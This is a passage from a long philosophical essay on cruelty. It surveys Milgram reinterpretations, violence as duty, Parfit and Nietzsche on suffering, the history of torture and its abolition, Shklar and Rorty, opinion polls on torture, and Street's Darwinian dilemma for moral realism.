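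Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that the men were obeying in the ordinary sense. They argue that participants identified with the experiment's scientific purpose and continued because they thought the work was worth doing. They point out that only the last of the experimenter's four standard prompts, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was plainly an order, and that in a later study by Burger nobody who heard it continued. In letters and questionnaires in the archive, many former participants said they were glad to have helped with valuable research.

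But by then Milgram had told them how valuable it was. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to recordings of 91 interviews from the minutes after the experiment, and the men who had gone to the end did not usually explain themselves by appealing to science. They tended to describe the situation as uncomfortable but harmless, and gave several reasons that do not fit together well. Haslam and Reicher's theory may still be right about why the men started and why they trusted the experimenter, but it is less convincing about what they were thinking at 400 volts.

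The sweating men felt an aversion to giving the shocks but continued anyway. Those who believed the experimenter's assurance that the shocks would do no lasting damage, or thought the research justified the shocks, did not see themselves as cruel. The experiment gives little reason to think that anyone stopped believing that cruelty is wrong. It shows that people who believe this can still cause what they take to be agony when a respectable person takes charge and nobody else objects.

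### Violence as a duty

Some people hurt others without an experimenter's urging because they think morality requires it. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and Tage Rai, the psychologist who had studied relativism and cheating, argued that most violence is of this kind. A father who beats a disobedient son, a gang that avenges a murdered member and a family that kills a daughter for dishonouring it all feel they ought to. In Fiske and Rai's view, violence is usually a way of creating, protecting or repairing a relationship, and perpetrators often overcome fear and reluctance to carry it out.

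There is plenty of evidence that such violence is common, and many societies prescribe revenge. The claim that most violence is of this kind is harder to defend. Perpetrators have a motive to say that they acted from duty, and if every attempt to keep a relationship in order counts as moral, so does a jealous husband's beating of his wife. Sassenrath, Keller and colleagues, in *I Like It Because It Hurts You*, link enjoyment of other people's suffering with a readiness to blame victims, which suggests that some people enjoy the suffering first and then decide that it was deserved.

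In 2017 Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested the popular idea that people can be cruel because they stop seeing their victims as fully human. In their surveys, people who thought the victims were less able to think and feel were more willing to accept sweatshops, experiments on animals, and drone strikes that kill bystanders. They were no more willing to accept capital punishment or drone strikes on terrorists. The researchers also found that describing a stranger in dehumanising rather than humanising language made participants more willing to harm him for money, but no more willing to harm him for something immoral he had done.

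The researchers concluded that people who want to punish someone want a victim who can suffer and understand why. Their participants were responding to imaginary harms, so the conclusion may not apply to real cruelty. If it does, reminding people that victims have feelings will not be enough to prevent cruelty. Such a reminder might shame a factory owner into treating his workers better, but it would not stop someone seeking revenge, who wants the victim to suffer.

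Empathy seems to depend on what people think of the victim. In 2006 Tania Singer and her colleagues had 32 volunteers play a game for money with two actors, one who played fairly and one who cheated. The researchers then scanned the volunteers' brains while they watched the actors receive painful shocks. Both men and women showed activity in regions associated with empathy for pain when the fair player was hurt. In men this response was much weaker for the cheat, and a region associated with reward became more active, especially in those who said they wanted revenge. In women the response to the cheat was only slightly weaker. The study was small, and activity in a reward region does not prove enjoyment. But the result fits Fiske and Rai's theory, because cheating was enough to reduce the men's concern for a player in pain.

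People who approve of violence in this way usually still judge that cruelty is wrong. They accept a justification for the pain, so they don't see it as cruelty. Agreement that cruelty is wrong may therefore survive almost any amount of approved violence, but it does little to protect people whose neighbours have decided to punish them.

### Nietzsche and Parfit on suffering

Even an avenger agrees that suffering is bad for the person who suffers, since that is why he inflicts it. Nietzsche seemed to deny even this. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he mocked people who want to abolish suffering, and said that the discipline of suffering had caused every improvement in humanity so far. Parfit regarded Nietzsche as the most influential and admired moral philosopher of the last two centuries, and so as a serious threat to the agreement that his Convergence Claim predicted.

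In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that Nietzsche disagrees with the rest of us less than he seems to. He noted that they both believed that nobody deserves to suffer. He thought that Nietzsche, who suffered a great deal, had tried to believe that suffering is good by persuading himself that everything is good, and that this effort led him to reason badly. Nietzsche also contradicted himself, and Parfit thought Nietzsche was not sane when he wrote some of his late works.

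Another of Parfit's arguments, which Alexander explains in *On What Matters by Derek Parfit*, is about language. Germans can use the verb *sollen* both for "you should not kill" and for "thou shalt not kill". The second is a command, and commands need someone to give them. Parfit thought Nietzsche had inherited from Christianity the idea that all moral claims are commands, and had therefore concluded that if there is no God, there is nothing we ought to do. On this reading, Nietzsche was attacking commands and had not considered whether anyone has a reason to prevent suffering.

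Christopher Janaway, in *Attitudes to suffering*, rejects most of this. Scholars still argue about the sanity of Nietzsche's last books, but he was certainly sane when he wrote *The Gay Science* and *Beyond Good and Evil*, which contain his main claims about suffering. He changed his mind over sixteen years of writing, as most authors would. He could also say yes to life without thinking that everything is good, just as we can love a city as it is without thinking that everything in it is good. As for commands, someone who thinks that nobody ought morally to do anything disagrees with Parfit, whatever the reason.

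Janaway mainly argues that Nietzsche had a sensible view of suffering, which Parfit overlooked. In *The Gay Science* Nietzsche complains that compassionate people rush to remove someone's pain without asking what it means in that person's life. Grief or illness can change what people understand and care about, and a life free of all distress would be small and cosy. Janaway mentions Kay Redfield Jamison, who had severe bipolar disorder and wrote that she thought she would choose to have it, because it had made her feel things more deeply.

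Parfit could accept all this and say that suffering is bad in itself but sometimes leads to something good, as a painful operation does. Janaway replies that a painless operation could have the same result, whereas Jamison's suffering is part of the good thing itself, which is growth through suffering. He admits that a good whole can have bad parts, but he finds it odd to say that a life is worse for lacking something we always have reason not to want. He prefers to say that suffering has no fixed value. Someone has reason to want it when it belongs to this kind of growth, and perhaps reason not to want it when it remains meaningless. The philosopher Ingmar Persson (2023), in *Smärtans och lidandets intrinsikala dålighet*, objects that suffering must be bad in itself for the sufferer if it is to do what Nietzsche's admirers want it to do. This seems right at least about hardship that makes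 people stronger, since there would be nothing to overcome if it were not bad.

This disagreement is about suffering and only indirectly about cruelty. If Janaway is right, Parfit was too confident that everyone would come to see suffering as bad in itself. But the idea of growth through suffering does not excuse the man with the stick, because a dog cannot make sense of its pain or fit it into the story of its life. Nietzsche himself wrote that the curse on humanity had been suffering without meaning.

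## How attitudes to cruelty have changed over history

Nietzsche thought that people once enjoyed cruelty openly and only later became ashamed of it. If he was right, the judgement that cruelty is wrong is fairly new, and whatever caused it could perhaps also end it. But people in the past may have condemned cruelty much as we do while accepting more excuses for it or ignoring more of its victims.

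### Seneca at the noon show

In the first century AD the philosopher Seneca went to the arena at midday, hoping for light relief, and found criminals killing one another without helmets or shields. Each winner had to fight the next man, and the crowd shouted for whippings when anyone hung back. Many spectators preferred this to the ordinary gladiators.

In the seventh letter of *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, Seneca describes a show in which criminals were killed, and he plainly expects his friend Lucilius to share his disgust. But he never says that the criminals should have lived. When he imagines Lucilius objecting that one of them was a highway robber who had killed a man, he grants that the robber deserved his punishment, and asks what the spectator has done to deserve to watch it. He worries mostly about what watching does to people, and says he came home more cruel himself. In a later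 letter he is more concerned for the victims, and complains that people kill a human being, who ought to be sacred to them, for sport.

Other Romans also treated cruelty as a serious fault. When Cicero prosecuted Verres, the former governor of Sicily, in 70 BC, he tried to horrify his readers with the story of a man whom Verres had flogged and crucified. He stressed that the victim was a Roman citizen, who kept saying so as he was beaten. The same punishment would have shocked far fewer people if the man had been a rebellious slave.

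William Stearns Davis, introducing Seneca's letter about the noon show (*Epistles* 7), took it to show that cultivated Romans were beginning to recoil from shows that still delighted the mob. This may be unfair to the mob, since almost none of their letters survive. Cicero wrote that ordinary spectators at Pompey's games in 55 BC pitied the elephants killed there and sensed that the animals had something in common with human beings. In the third century Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, condemned the gladiators' fights outright, writing in *Ad Donatum* that "man is slaughtered that man may be gratified". People disapproved of the arena throughout its history, but for centuries they were too few, or cared too little, to close it.

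### Montaigne and the crowds

The French essayist Michel de Montaigne (1533–1592) lived through decades of religious civil war. In *On Cruelty*, he says that he mortally hates cruelty "both by nature and judgment", meaning that he both feels an aversion to it and judges it wrong. He could not watch someone wring a chicken's neck without distress. He thought that any punishment harsher than a simple death was pure cruelty, at a time when courts across Europe burned people alive and broke them on the wheel.

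Montaigne had seen soldiers invent new tortures merely to enjoy the groans of the dying, and would hardly have believed it if he hadn't. He feared that nature had given human beings "a kind of instinct to inhumanity", because he thought that nobody enjoys watching animals play together but everyone enjoys watching them tear each other apart. The popularity of kitten videos suggests that he was wrong to think nobody enjoys watching animals play.

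In Rome, Montaigne came upon the execution of a famous robber called Catena. The crowd showed no emotion as the hangman strangled him, but when the hangman began to cut up the corpse, people cried out at every blow as if they could feel it. Catena could no longer be hurt, so their horror was at the act of cutting, much as people flinch from firing a gun they know to be fake. Montaigne concluded that if courts wanted to frighten the public, they should save their terrible punishments for dead bodies.

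Crowds also paid to see animals suffer. Londoners watched dogs attack a chained bear, and at midsummer Parisians burned cats alive over a bonfire. The historian Macaulay joked that the Puritans hated bear-baiting for the pleasure it gave spectators rather than the pain it gave the bear. Parliament outlawed animal baiting in 1835. If a man had jabbed a tied-up dog in the London of 1600, a few people might have objected, as Montaigne would have, but more would probably have wanted to join in.

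Attitudes to hurting animals for fun have changed a great deal. Attitudes to cruelty against people have changed mainly in which punishments people accept as justified and whom they see as a proper target. Seneca, Cicero and the crowd at Catena's execution could all recognise cruelty, but each overlooked much of it.

### Why courts gave up torture

In 1757 Robert-François Damiens stabbed King Louis XV of France, wounding him slightly. Executioners in Paris tore his flesh with pincers and then used horses to pull him apart in front of a large crowd. Courts in much of Europe also tortured suspects to make them confess. By the end of the 1780s most of this had become illegal. Prussia abolished judicial torture in 1754, Sweden in 1772, Austria and Bohemia in 1776, and France in two steps in 1780 and 1788. Public execution lasted longer. Britain held its last public hanging in 1868, and France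 its last public guillotining in 1939.

The historian Lynn Hunt, in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), gives novels much of the credit for turning readers against torture. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and *Clarissa* (1747–48) and Rousseau's *Julie* (1761) are told through letters, which let readers follow the thoughts of a servant girl or a young woman in trouble. Hunt argues that this taught readers to see people of other classes and the other sex as having feelings like their own. In her account, readers also came to regard each person's body as belonging to that person alone, and torture began to look like an outrage against someone like themselves.

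Hunt's best evidence is a change in Voltaire's views. In 1762 a court in Toulouse had a Protestant named Jean Calas tortured and broken on the wheel for supposedly murdering his son. Voltaire campaigned to clear his name, but at first he attacked the judges' religious bigotry and said little against torture itself. He objected to torture only some years later, after the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria had published his famous attack on it in 1764. If Hunt is right, even a writer as humane as Voltaire had to learn to see torture as cruel.

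The timing does not fit perfectly. Frederick the Great restricted torture in Prussia to a few grave crimes in June 1740, five months before *Pamela* appeared. People who cry over fiction can also be very cruel. In *Cowardice, Mother of Cruelty*, Montaigne tells of Alexander, the tyrant of Pheres, who had people murdered every day but stayed away from tragedies for fear that his citizens would see him weep for Hecuba. A well-known 2013 study found that reading a few pages of literary fiction made people better at recognising others' feelings, but later attempts to repeat it mostly failed. Reading novels for years may do more than reading a few pages.

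The legal historian John Langbein offered a less uplifting explanation in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977). Continental courts could sentence someone to death for a serious crime only if they had two eyewitnesses or a confession, so when they lacked witnesses, judges tortured suspects to make them confess. From the seventeenth century, courts could send people to the galleys or the workhouse on weaker evidence. They needed confessions less, and torture was already in decline by the time the reformers attacked it. This explains why governments were able to give up torture, but not why so many people came to call it barbaric. Hunt wants to explain the change in opinion, so both may be right.

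### Pinker and the historians

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker places these reforms within a much longer decline of violence. He calls the period a humanitarian revolution, and includes in it the end of witch-hunts, the campaign against slavery and the reduction in the number of crimes punishable by death. Like Hunt, he emphasises reading. He doubts that wealth was the cause, because most Europeans became richer only in the nineteenth century, well after the output of books had risen.

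Historians replied to Pinker, notably in *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), a collection edited by Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale. The medievalist Sara Butler criticises him for relying on popular books and a tourist museum for his account of medieval torture. Some of the instruments in such museums were invented after the Middle Ages. She also thinks his medieval murder rates depend on patchy records and guesses about town populations.

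These are fair complaints, but they matter less for attitudes to cruelty than for the history of violence. Murder rates are poor evidence of what people approve of, and nobody disputes that French law allowed judges to order torture in 1750 and forbade it in 1790. The more damaging criticism is that the reforms left out some victims. European traders shipped more Africans into slavery in the 1780s than in almost any other decade. Caroline Elkins, another contributor, describes British officials using brutal methods throughout the empire in the twentieth century, including the torture of detainees in Kenya in the 1950s.

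But the officials in Kenya hid what they were doing, while the men who executed Damiens had sold, or at least let others sell, the view from the windows. Darius Rejali argues in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that as journalists and monitors began to watch them, police in democracies turned to methods that leave few marks, such as electric shocks and forced standing. Condemnation of torture had made torturers careful but had not stopped them.

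Hiding cruelty can also protect the public from its own feelings. In 1849 Charles Dickens watched the hanging of a married couple in London and wrote to *The Times* that the crowd's wickedness and levity had appalled him more than the gibbet. He asked the government to move hangings inside the prison. V. A. C. Gatrell argues in *The Hanging Tree* (1994) that the polite classes were often more squeamish than sympathetic, and wanted above all not to see hangings. Michel Foucault had already argued in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) that states replaced the scaffold with the prison because the prison controls people better.

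If Gatrell is right about many of the reformers, some of what looks like a change in moral judgement was a change in what people could bear to see. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reformers also abolished judicial torture, which most courts already conducted in cellars, out of public view.

### Putting cruelty first

Judith Shklar, a political theorist at Harvard, offered another way to describe the change in *Putting Cruelty First* (1982). The paper begins with a devout Catholic friend who asked her why liberals "bring everything down to cruelty". He was a gentle man who thought cruelty a dreadful vice, but he believed pride was worse, because pride is the rejection of God and leads to every other sin. Shklar concluded that people can agree about what is wrong and still rank the wrongs very differently.

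The ranking determines what can excuse cruelty. A judge who thinks offending God is the worst thing a person can do may hate cruelty and still burn a heretic, but a judge who puts cruelty first has no greater evil to justify the burning. Shklar's examples were Montaigne and the eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu, both former magistrates in Bordeaux. They noticed that courts punished heresy and sexual sins, which involved no cruelty, with torture. They were equally sceptical when rulers pleaded necessity, since rulers often called something necessary when they only wanted it.

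The condemnation of cruelty is much older than the view that it is the worst evil. According to Kirkus Reviews, Shklar found in *Ordinary Vices* that cruelty received surprisingly little attention in Aristotle's and Thomas Aquinas's lists of evils. Aquinas did call it a sin, the opposite of clemency, but discussed it only briefly.

Shklar acknowledged the difficulties of ranking cruelty as the worst vice. Doing so puts a person at odds with religion and with most politics. Anyone who is horrified by cruelty above all else will see it everywhere and may come to despise human beings, as Montaigne did when he decided that animals were morally superior to us. To escape this disgust, people idealise the victims, as Montaigne did with peasants and conquered Indian kings and Dickens did with children. Shklar doubted that many people besides Montaigne would accept all these consequences.

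Shklar's definition of cruelty is narrow. She means the wilful infliction of physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear, so a jailer who lets prisoners freeze out of laziness is not cruel. Her phrase "putting cruelty first" also has two possible meanings. Someone might put cruelty first by never being cruel, or by trying to reduce the total amount of cruelty, which could mean torturing one man to stop a gang of torturers. Shklar wrote that nothing excuses acts of cruelty, which fits the first meaning.

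Gómez Ramos (2019), in *La insuficiencia política del ‘rechazo de la crueldad’*, doubts that one moral emotion is enough to support a theory of democracy. Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, defends Shklar by stressing her concern with what institutions do when some people have power over others. That reading makes her view more useful for judging governments but less useful for judging cruelty to animals.

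### Rorty's historical accident

In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), the American philosopher Richard Rorty defined liberals as people who think that cruelty is the worst thing we do, and credited the definition to Shklar. In her essay, though, she says that putting cruelty first goes well beyond liberalism.

Rorty held that nobody can prove to a person who does not already care that cruelty is horrible, because every argument for it is circular. He thought liberals hate cruelty because of their upbringing and the course of European history, which could have gone otherwise. He claimed that they can know all this and remain as committed as before, even to the point of dying for the belief. He called someone who manages this a liberal ironist.

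The ironist's position is consistent. Montaigne held something close to it four centuries earlier. He called his own innocence "casual and accidental" and credited it to his birth and upbringing, yet he said that no temptation had ever changed his horror of most vices. The fact that an attitude has a history doesn't by itself count against it, as Blackburn also argued about kicking dogs.

It is harder to say whether most people could live as ironists. The experiments in which reading about relativism made people more willing to cheat are weak evidence that they could not. Rorty also suggested that Danes and Italians who hid Jews from the Nazis would have said they did it for a fellow Jutlander or a fellow parent, and seldom for "a fellow human being". In *Solidarity in the Conversation of Humankind* (1995), Norman Geras checked this against rescuers' testimony and found that many of them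 did appeal to common humanity. People do not always know why they acted, but if those who risked their lives commonly thought that everybody has a claim on them, they are not the examples of irony that Rorty needs.

Rorty's definition of a liberal does not fit everyone who identifies as one. After a Senate report described how the CIA treated prisoners, Pew Research Center (2014) found that 65 per cent of liberal Democrats thought the methods unjustified, compared with 32 per cent of other Democrats. About a third of the liberal Democrats, then, did not call them unjustified. Americans use "liberal" for a position on the left, which is not quite what Rorty meant, but he would have expected the two groups to overlap heavily.

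Parfit would say that a commitment to opposing cruelty is worth having only if everyone has a reason to oppose cruelty, and that Rorty has given up that reason. Rorty would answer that such a reason never stopped a torturer. He is probably right, but the reason may still exist. A more practical worry is that a commitment that arose by accident could disappear the same way. Rorty accepted this. He thought that the future depended on small contingent facts and that nothing in human nature guaranteed a good outcome.

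### Safety and threat

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think the change was less accidental than Rorty supposed. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that hostility to outsiders benefited early human groups, because strangers might raid the camp, carry unfamiliar diseases or compete for scarce food, and there were no courts or markets to make dealing with them safe. But conditions varied, so natural selection may have favoured a flexible response over fixed hostility. Some water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet only if they detect traces of a predator while they are developing. Buchanan and Powell argue that moral concern works similarly, becoming exclusive where people detect signs of threat and capable of extending to strangers, and to animals, where they don't.

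On this theory, concern for outsiders is contingent in the strict sense, because it develops fairly reliably in safe conditions but shrinks when people become afraid. The widening of concern over the last three centuries would then owe a great deal to better policing, public health and trade. The theory would also explain why propagandists describe their targets as vermin or invaders, since an imagined threat reduces concern as effectively as a real one.

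The theory is hard to test against history because safety, wealth, literacy and government all grew together, and because it does not specify how much safety is enough. But it does predict that, even today, support for cruelty to enemies should rise when people feel threatened, even if their general opinion of cruelty stays the same.

### What people now say about torture

*People on War* (2016), an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) survey on the rules of war, questioned about 17,000 people in 16 countries and found that two thirds of them thought torture was wrong. It also asked, as the ICRC had in 1999, whether a captured enemy combatant could be tortured to obtain important military information. Rappler gives the answers from both years.

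| May captors torture an enemy combatant for information? | 1999 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| No | 66% | 48% |
| Yes | 28% | 36% |
| Don't know, or no answer | 6% | 16% |

Between the 1999 and 2016 surveys, opposition to torture fell by 18 points, but support rose by only 8. The share of people who did not know or would not say rose by the other 10 points, so doubt about the rule against torture grew as well as rejection of it. The 1999 survey left out China (ICRC, 2016), so the two surveys covered slightly different countries. Adding China cannot explain the rise in support, because only 15 per cent of people there accepted torture in 2016, but other differences between the samples might explain part of it.

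The gap between the answers to the two questions in 2016 also shows that many people who call torture wrong in general would not rule it out in a particular case if there were something to gain from it.

The differences between countries only partly support Buchanan and Powell. The ICRC (2016) found that people in countries affected by conflict were significantly more willing to accept the torture of a captured combatant. Acceptance was highest in Nigeria at 70 per cent, followed by Israel at 50 per cent and the United States at 46 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum's *America is more accepting of torture than most other countries* (2016). But Sight Magazine reports acceptance of only 20 per cent among Syrians and 18 per cent in South Sudan, though both countries were at war. Swissinfo reports about the same level, a fifth, in peaceful Switzerland. The Syrians were refugees in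 Lebanon, and some may have seen themselves or their relatives as the likely victims. Perhaps fear makes people accept torture mainly when they expect their own side to do it.

American pollsters have asked about torture more often, though rarely in the same words. In Gallup (2005), 38 per cent said they would be willing to have the government torture suspected terrorists who might know about future attacks. In Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture* (2009), 15 per cent said torturing suspected terrorists was often justified and 34 per cent said it was sometimes justified. Pew described opinion as fairly stable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in March 2016, reported by Time, found that 63 per cent thought torture should often or sometimes be used to get information, up from about half in earlier years. Polling began on the day of the Brussels bombings, and two thirds of respondents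 expected a terrorist attack in the United States within six months. Buchanan and Powell would predict this rise, although one poll cannot show that fear caused it.

Answers to polls about torture depend a good deal on the wording. YouGov's *Most Americans think torture can be justified* (2014) found that only 24 per cent of respondents thought torturing suspects who might know of future attacks was never justified. Yet almost nobody accepted "rectal feeding", one of the methods in the Senate report on the CIA. In polls from the same period, people accepted sleep deprivation much more readily than electric shocks or waterboarding. A person can approve of "torture" while thinking of something fairly mild, then feel averse to it again when told what happens to the prisoner.

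The ICRC's next large survey, *Millennials on War*, interviewed only younger adults, so it cannot show whether opposition kept falling. More recent polls concern other kinds of violence. In December 2025, after American forces had attacked boats suspected of smuggling drugs, YouGov (2025) found that Americans were more than twice as likely to call killing survivors unjustified as justified. This suggests that many people object to killing even a feared enemy once he is helpless.

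Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, reports that 68 per cent of Americans think the death penalty for murder is morally justified, while 59 per cent think it does not deter serious crime. At least 27 per cent must therefore hold both views, presumably because they think murderers deserve to die whether or not it prevents anything.

In October 2026, after the US military had announced that it would livestream the execution by firing squad of Nidal Hasan, who murdered 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, President Trump said that it would not (YouGov, 2026). YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans oppose livestreaming executions* (2026), a poll from the same month, also found that more people favoured the death penalty for murder than opposed it. Many Americans therefore seem to share Seneca's view that a highway robber may deserve to die but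 nobody should sit and watch.

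## If we had evolved to approve of cruelty

The Roman crowds, Montaigne and the Americans who answer polls about torture are all human. Even if all humans had always condemned cruelty, evolution might instead have produced creatures who did not.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that if people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of stopping them. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intelligence had developed about as far as ours. On this theory, an animal that snatches food from a companion regrets it later, because its hunger passes and is hard to recall while its attachment to its companions lasts. Once it can talk, the others can also tell it how they expect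 it to behave. An intelligent bee who had spared her brother would therefore feel guilty.

The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin replied in his second edition (1874) that many of the peoples he called savages limited theirs by killing baby girls, among other methods, so he doubted that cleverer bees would be any gentler. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the brutality of bees moral, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. She feared that human virtue would not survive if people generally accepted his theory. Darwin hoped that few people held their belief in virtue "on so weak a tenure".

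Cobbe worried about how people would behave if they believed Darwin, which is a question for psychologists. Sidgwick's remark is harder to answer. He assumed that a bee who thought hard enough would notice something wrong with killing her brother, although Darwin's bee has only a bee's instincts to reason from. Parfit would agree with Sidgwick that there is something for her to notice.

Darwin's bees think the good of the hive justifies killing, but they could consistently condemn a bee who pulled the wings off a drone for amusement, so they do not quite approve of cruelty. A social species that approved of torment for its own sake would have trouble raising its young. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, suggests that we should expect sympathy in social animals that gain a lot from cooperating and invest heavily in their offspring. So evolution could more easily have given us different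 excuses for killing, or no concern at all for dogs, than a general love of torture. But philosophers can test a theory of what makes cruelty wrong against any possible mind, even one that evolution would hardly ever produce.

### The coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures on Kant, Gibbard (1999) imagines a person who aims above all to make other people suffer. He calls him Caligula, after the Roman emperor reputed to have tortured people for entertainment. This Caligula knows every relevant fact, including exactly how much his victims suffer, and he reasons perfectly. His aims are also consistent, so nobody can show him that torture defeats some other purpose he has.

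Most real tormentors are not like Caligula. The man with the stick may never have thought about what the dog feels, and he probably wants his neighbours to like him. Williams's husband is more like Caligula, because no amount of clear thinking would change him. But he is merely unmoved by his wife's unhappiness, while Caligula wants his victims to be unhappy.

Parfit would say that Caligula has a decisive reason to stop torturing people and fails to respond to it. But Caligula, who is as clever and well informed as anyone, could say that we are the ones failing to respond to a decisive reason to torture. Sharon Street used evolutionary theory to argue that philosophers like Parfit have no good reply.

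### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against everyone who believes in truths about value that do not depend on what anyone values. She calls such people realists. Parfit later called his own view "Non-Realist Cognitivism", because he did not think these truths describe a special part of reality, but he is a realist in her sense. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

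1. Realists think that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include our desires, our feelings of approval and our considered judgements.
2. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on those attitudes.
3. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths or that it had something to do with them.
4. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our value judgements are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
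5. If it had something to do with them, selection must have favoured our ancestors for grasping those truths, but there is a better scientific explanation of our attitudes.
6. So realists cannot account for the influence of evolution on our values, and we should give up realism.

Realists believe that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks about them, though they can depend on people's attitudes in other ways. Hitler, for example, would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists claim that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thinks about it.

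Street's evidence for the influence of selection is the pattern in what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reasons to stay alive, to favour their own children over strangers, to repay kindness and to punish deliberate harm. They could have thought that generosity deserved punishment, or that they owed more to strangers than to their children, but creatures who thought so would have left fewer descendants.

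Street thinks that people inherit simple tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, rather than moral judgements themselves. These tendencies influence the judgements people later make with the help of language and reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, men would often have felt that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers would not have held it against them. Our considered morality would presumably have reflected this. Street acknowledges that the details are speculative and that her conclusion holds only if the evolutionary story is roughly right.

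Suppose a realist says that selection had nothing to do with the truth about value. Street replies that relying on our evolved attitudes would then be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could get there only by luck. The realist may answer that people can reflect on their values and correct their mistakes. It is uncertain how much people do this. *Insight, Consistency, and Plans for Living* (Gibbard, 2007) begins with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that people mostly jump to moral conclusions through emotional judgements. But Street's objection would apply even to people who reflected constantly, because they can test a value only against their other values. If selection has distorted all of them, reflection can't be relied on to correct the distortion.

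The realist's other option is to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise truths about value. Parfit once suggested that selection favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. We pull our hands away from hot surfaces because creatures with that reflex did better, and we feel that a kindness calls for a kindness in return because creatures with that feeling did better too. The feeling had this effect whether or not we ought to return kindnesses. It is also unclear how grasping a truth about reasons would have helped anyone survive, since such a truth, unlike a fire, cannot injure a creature that fails to notice it.

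Her best point concerns outsiders. People tend to think that belonging to another group is a reason to treat someone worse, and hardly any realist would say that we evolved to think so because it is true. If natural selection helped people to see moral truths, it is odd that they saw them so much more clearly within their own group. People also tend to condemn cruelty less firmly when the victim is an outsider.

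Street thinks that realists only postpone the problem if they explain an ability to see moral truths as a by-product of some other useful ability, as our talent for astrophysics must be. An ability to recognise independent truths about value would have to be complicated and specialised, and it is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by accident. If it did not arise by accident, the realist has to explain how selection favoured it.

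### Replies on the realist's behalf

Parfit answered in the second volume of *On What Matters* with a story about a despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We could not do it, but the clock might still be right. Similarly, Parfit thought nobody could show that selection had led us to true beliefs about value without assuming that some of those beliefs are true.

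Parfit argued that evolution probably had not produced most of our normative beliefs, and conceded that if it had, this would count strongly against them. Chappell thinks the concession was a mistake. If evolution did not cause a belief, then upbringing or some other natural process did. Parfit accepted that truths about reasons have no causal influence on anything, so he had no reason to be more suspicious of evolution than of any other cause. Chappell also objects to making our confidence that cruelty is wrong depend on an unsettled question in biology.

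Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accepted that evolution casts doubt on some moral beliefs, but argued in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012) that it does not undermine Sidgwick's principle that each of us should give the good of any other individual as much weight as our own. Natural selection would explain why we favour ourselves and our children, but it would tend to eliminate anyone who gave equal weight to strangers. They concluded that people must have reached the principle by reasoning. They answered the objection about by-products by arguing that we need no special moral sense for this, because we evolved a general ability to reason, which lets us do higher mathematics as well as plan a hunt.

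This is a promising account of how people came to think that cruelty to outsiders is as bad as cruelty to friends, although safer living conditions may be part of the explanation, as Buchanan and Powell argue. It does not explain how we know that suffering is bad. Under Sidgwick's principle, we should count the dog's suffering equally, but that gives us no reason to spare the dog unless suffering is bad. In 2014 Guy Kahane pointed out that evolution explains our belief that suffering is bad at least as easily as it explains our favouritism. If such an explanation discredits the favouritism, it discredits this belief too, and if we may keep the belief, the favouritism may also survive. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument therefore defends the claim that all suffering counts equally, which is the less important half of the case against cruelty.

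Other realists have tried to show that one or other side of the dilemma is harmless. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, contends that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have an acceptable reply whether or not a normative claim, such as that suffering is bad, is true. If it is true, selection led us to a true belief by making us hate pain, though not because the belief was true. If it is false, we should expect to be mistaken about value, and the realist can admit it. The argument doesn't settle whether the claim is true, but it is meant to show that the dilemma gives realists no reasons to doubt moral knowledge beyond those they already had.

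### Winning the moral lottery

Chappell gives the most thorough defence of Parfit's side. He agrees that people could hold any number of consistent moral views, including the view that pain is good, and that moral truths play no part in causing our beliefs. But he denies that this should shake our confidence in those beliefs. He argues that if we discovered an alien species, we would judge its moral reliability by whether its members were kind to one another or enjoyed gratuitous torture. We can judge our own species the same way, and conclude that social life happened to give us roughly the right sympathies.

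Street replies that this is like insisting, with no independent evidence, that one has won the New York Lottery. There are vastly many consistent sets of values, so the realist should conclude that we are probably among the losers, along with Caligula. Chappell answers that we assign equal odds to lottery tickets because we know the winner is picked at random, and the truth about suffering was not picked that way. He thinks pain is far more likely to be bad than good, and sees no reason to start from equal odds.

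Chappell admits that we were lucky to acquire the right sympathies, but denies that this makes our judgements lucky guesses. A doctor may have been lucky to get into medical school, but her diagnoses can still be reliable. However, we can check the doctor's diagnoses by seeing whether her patients recover, whereas we can check our moral views only against our other moral views. Chappell accepts this, and thinks that some of our other beliefs are in the same position. Someone who took every past sunrise as evidence that the sun would not rise tomorrow could be consistent, and we could not refute him without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

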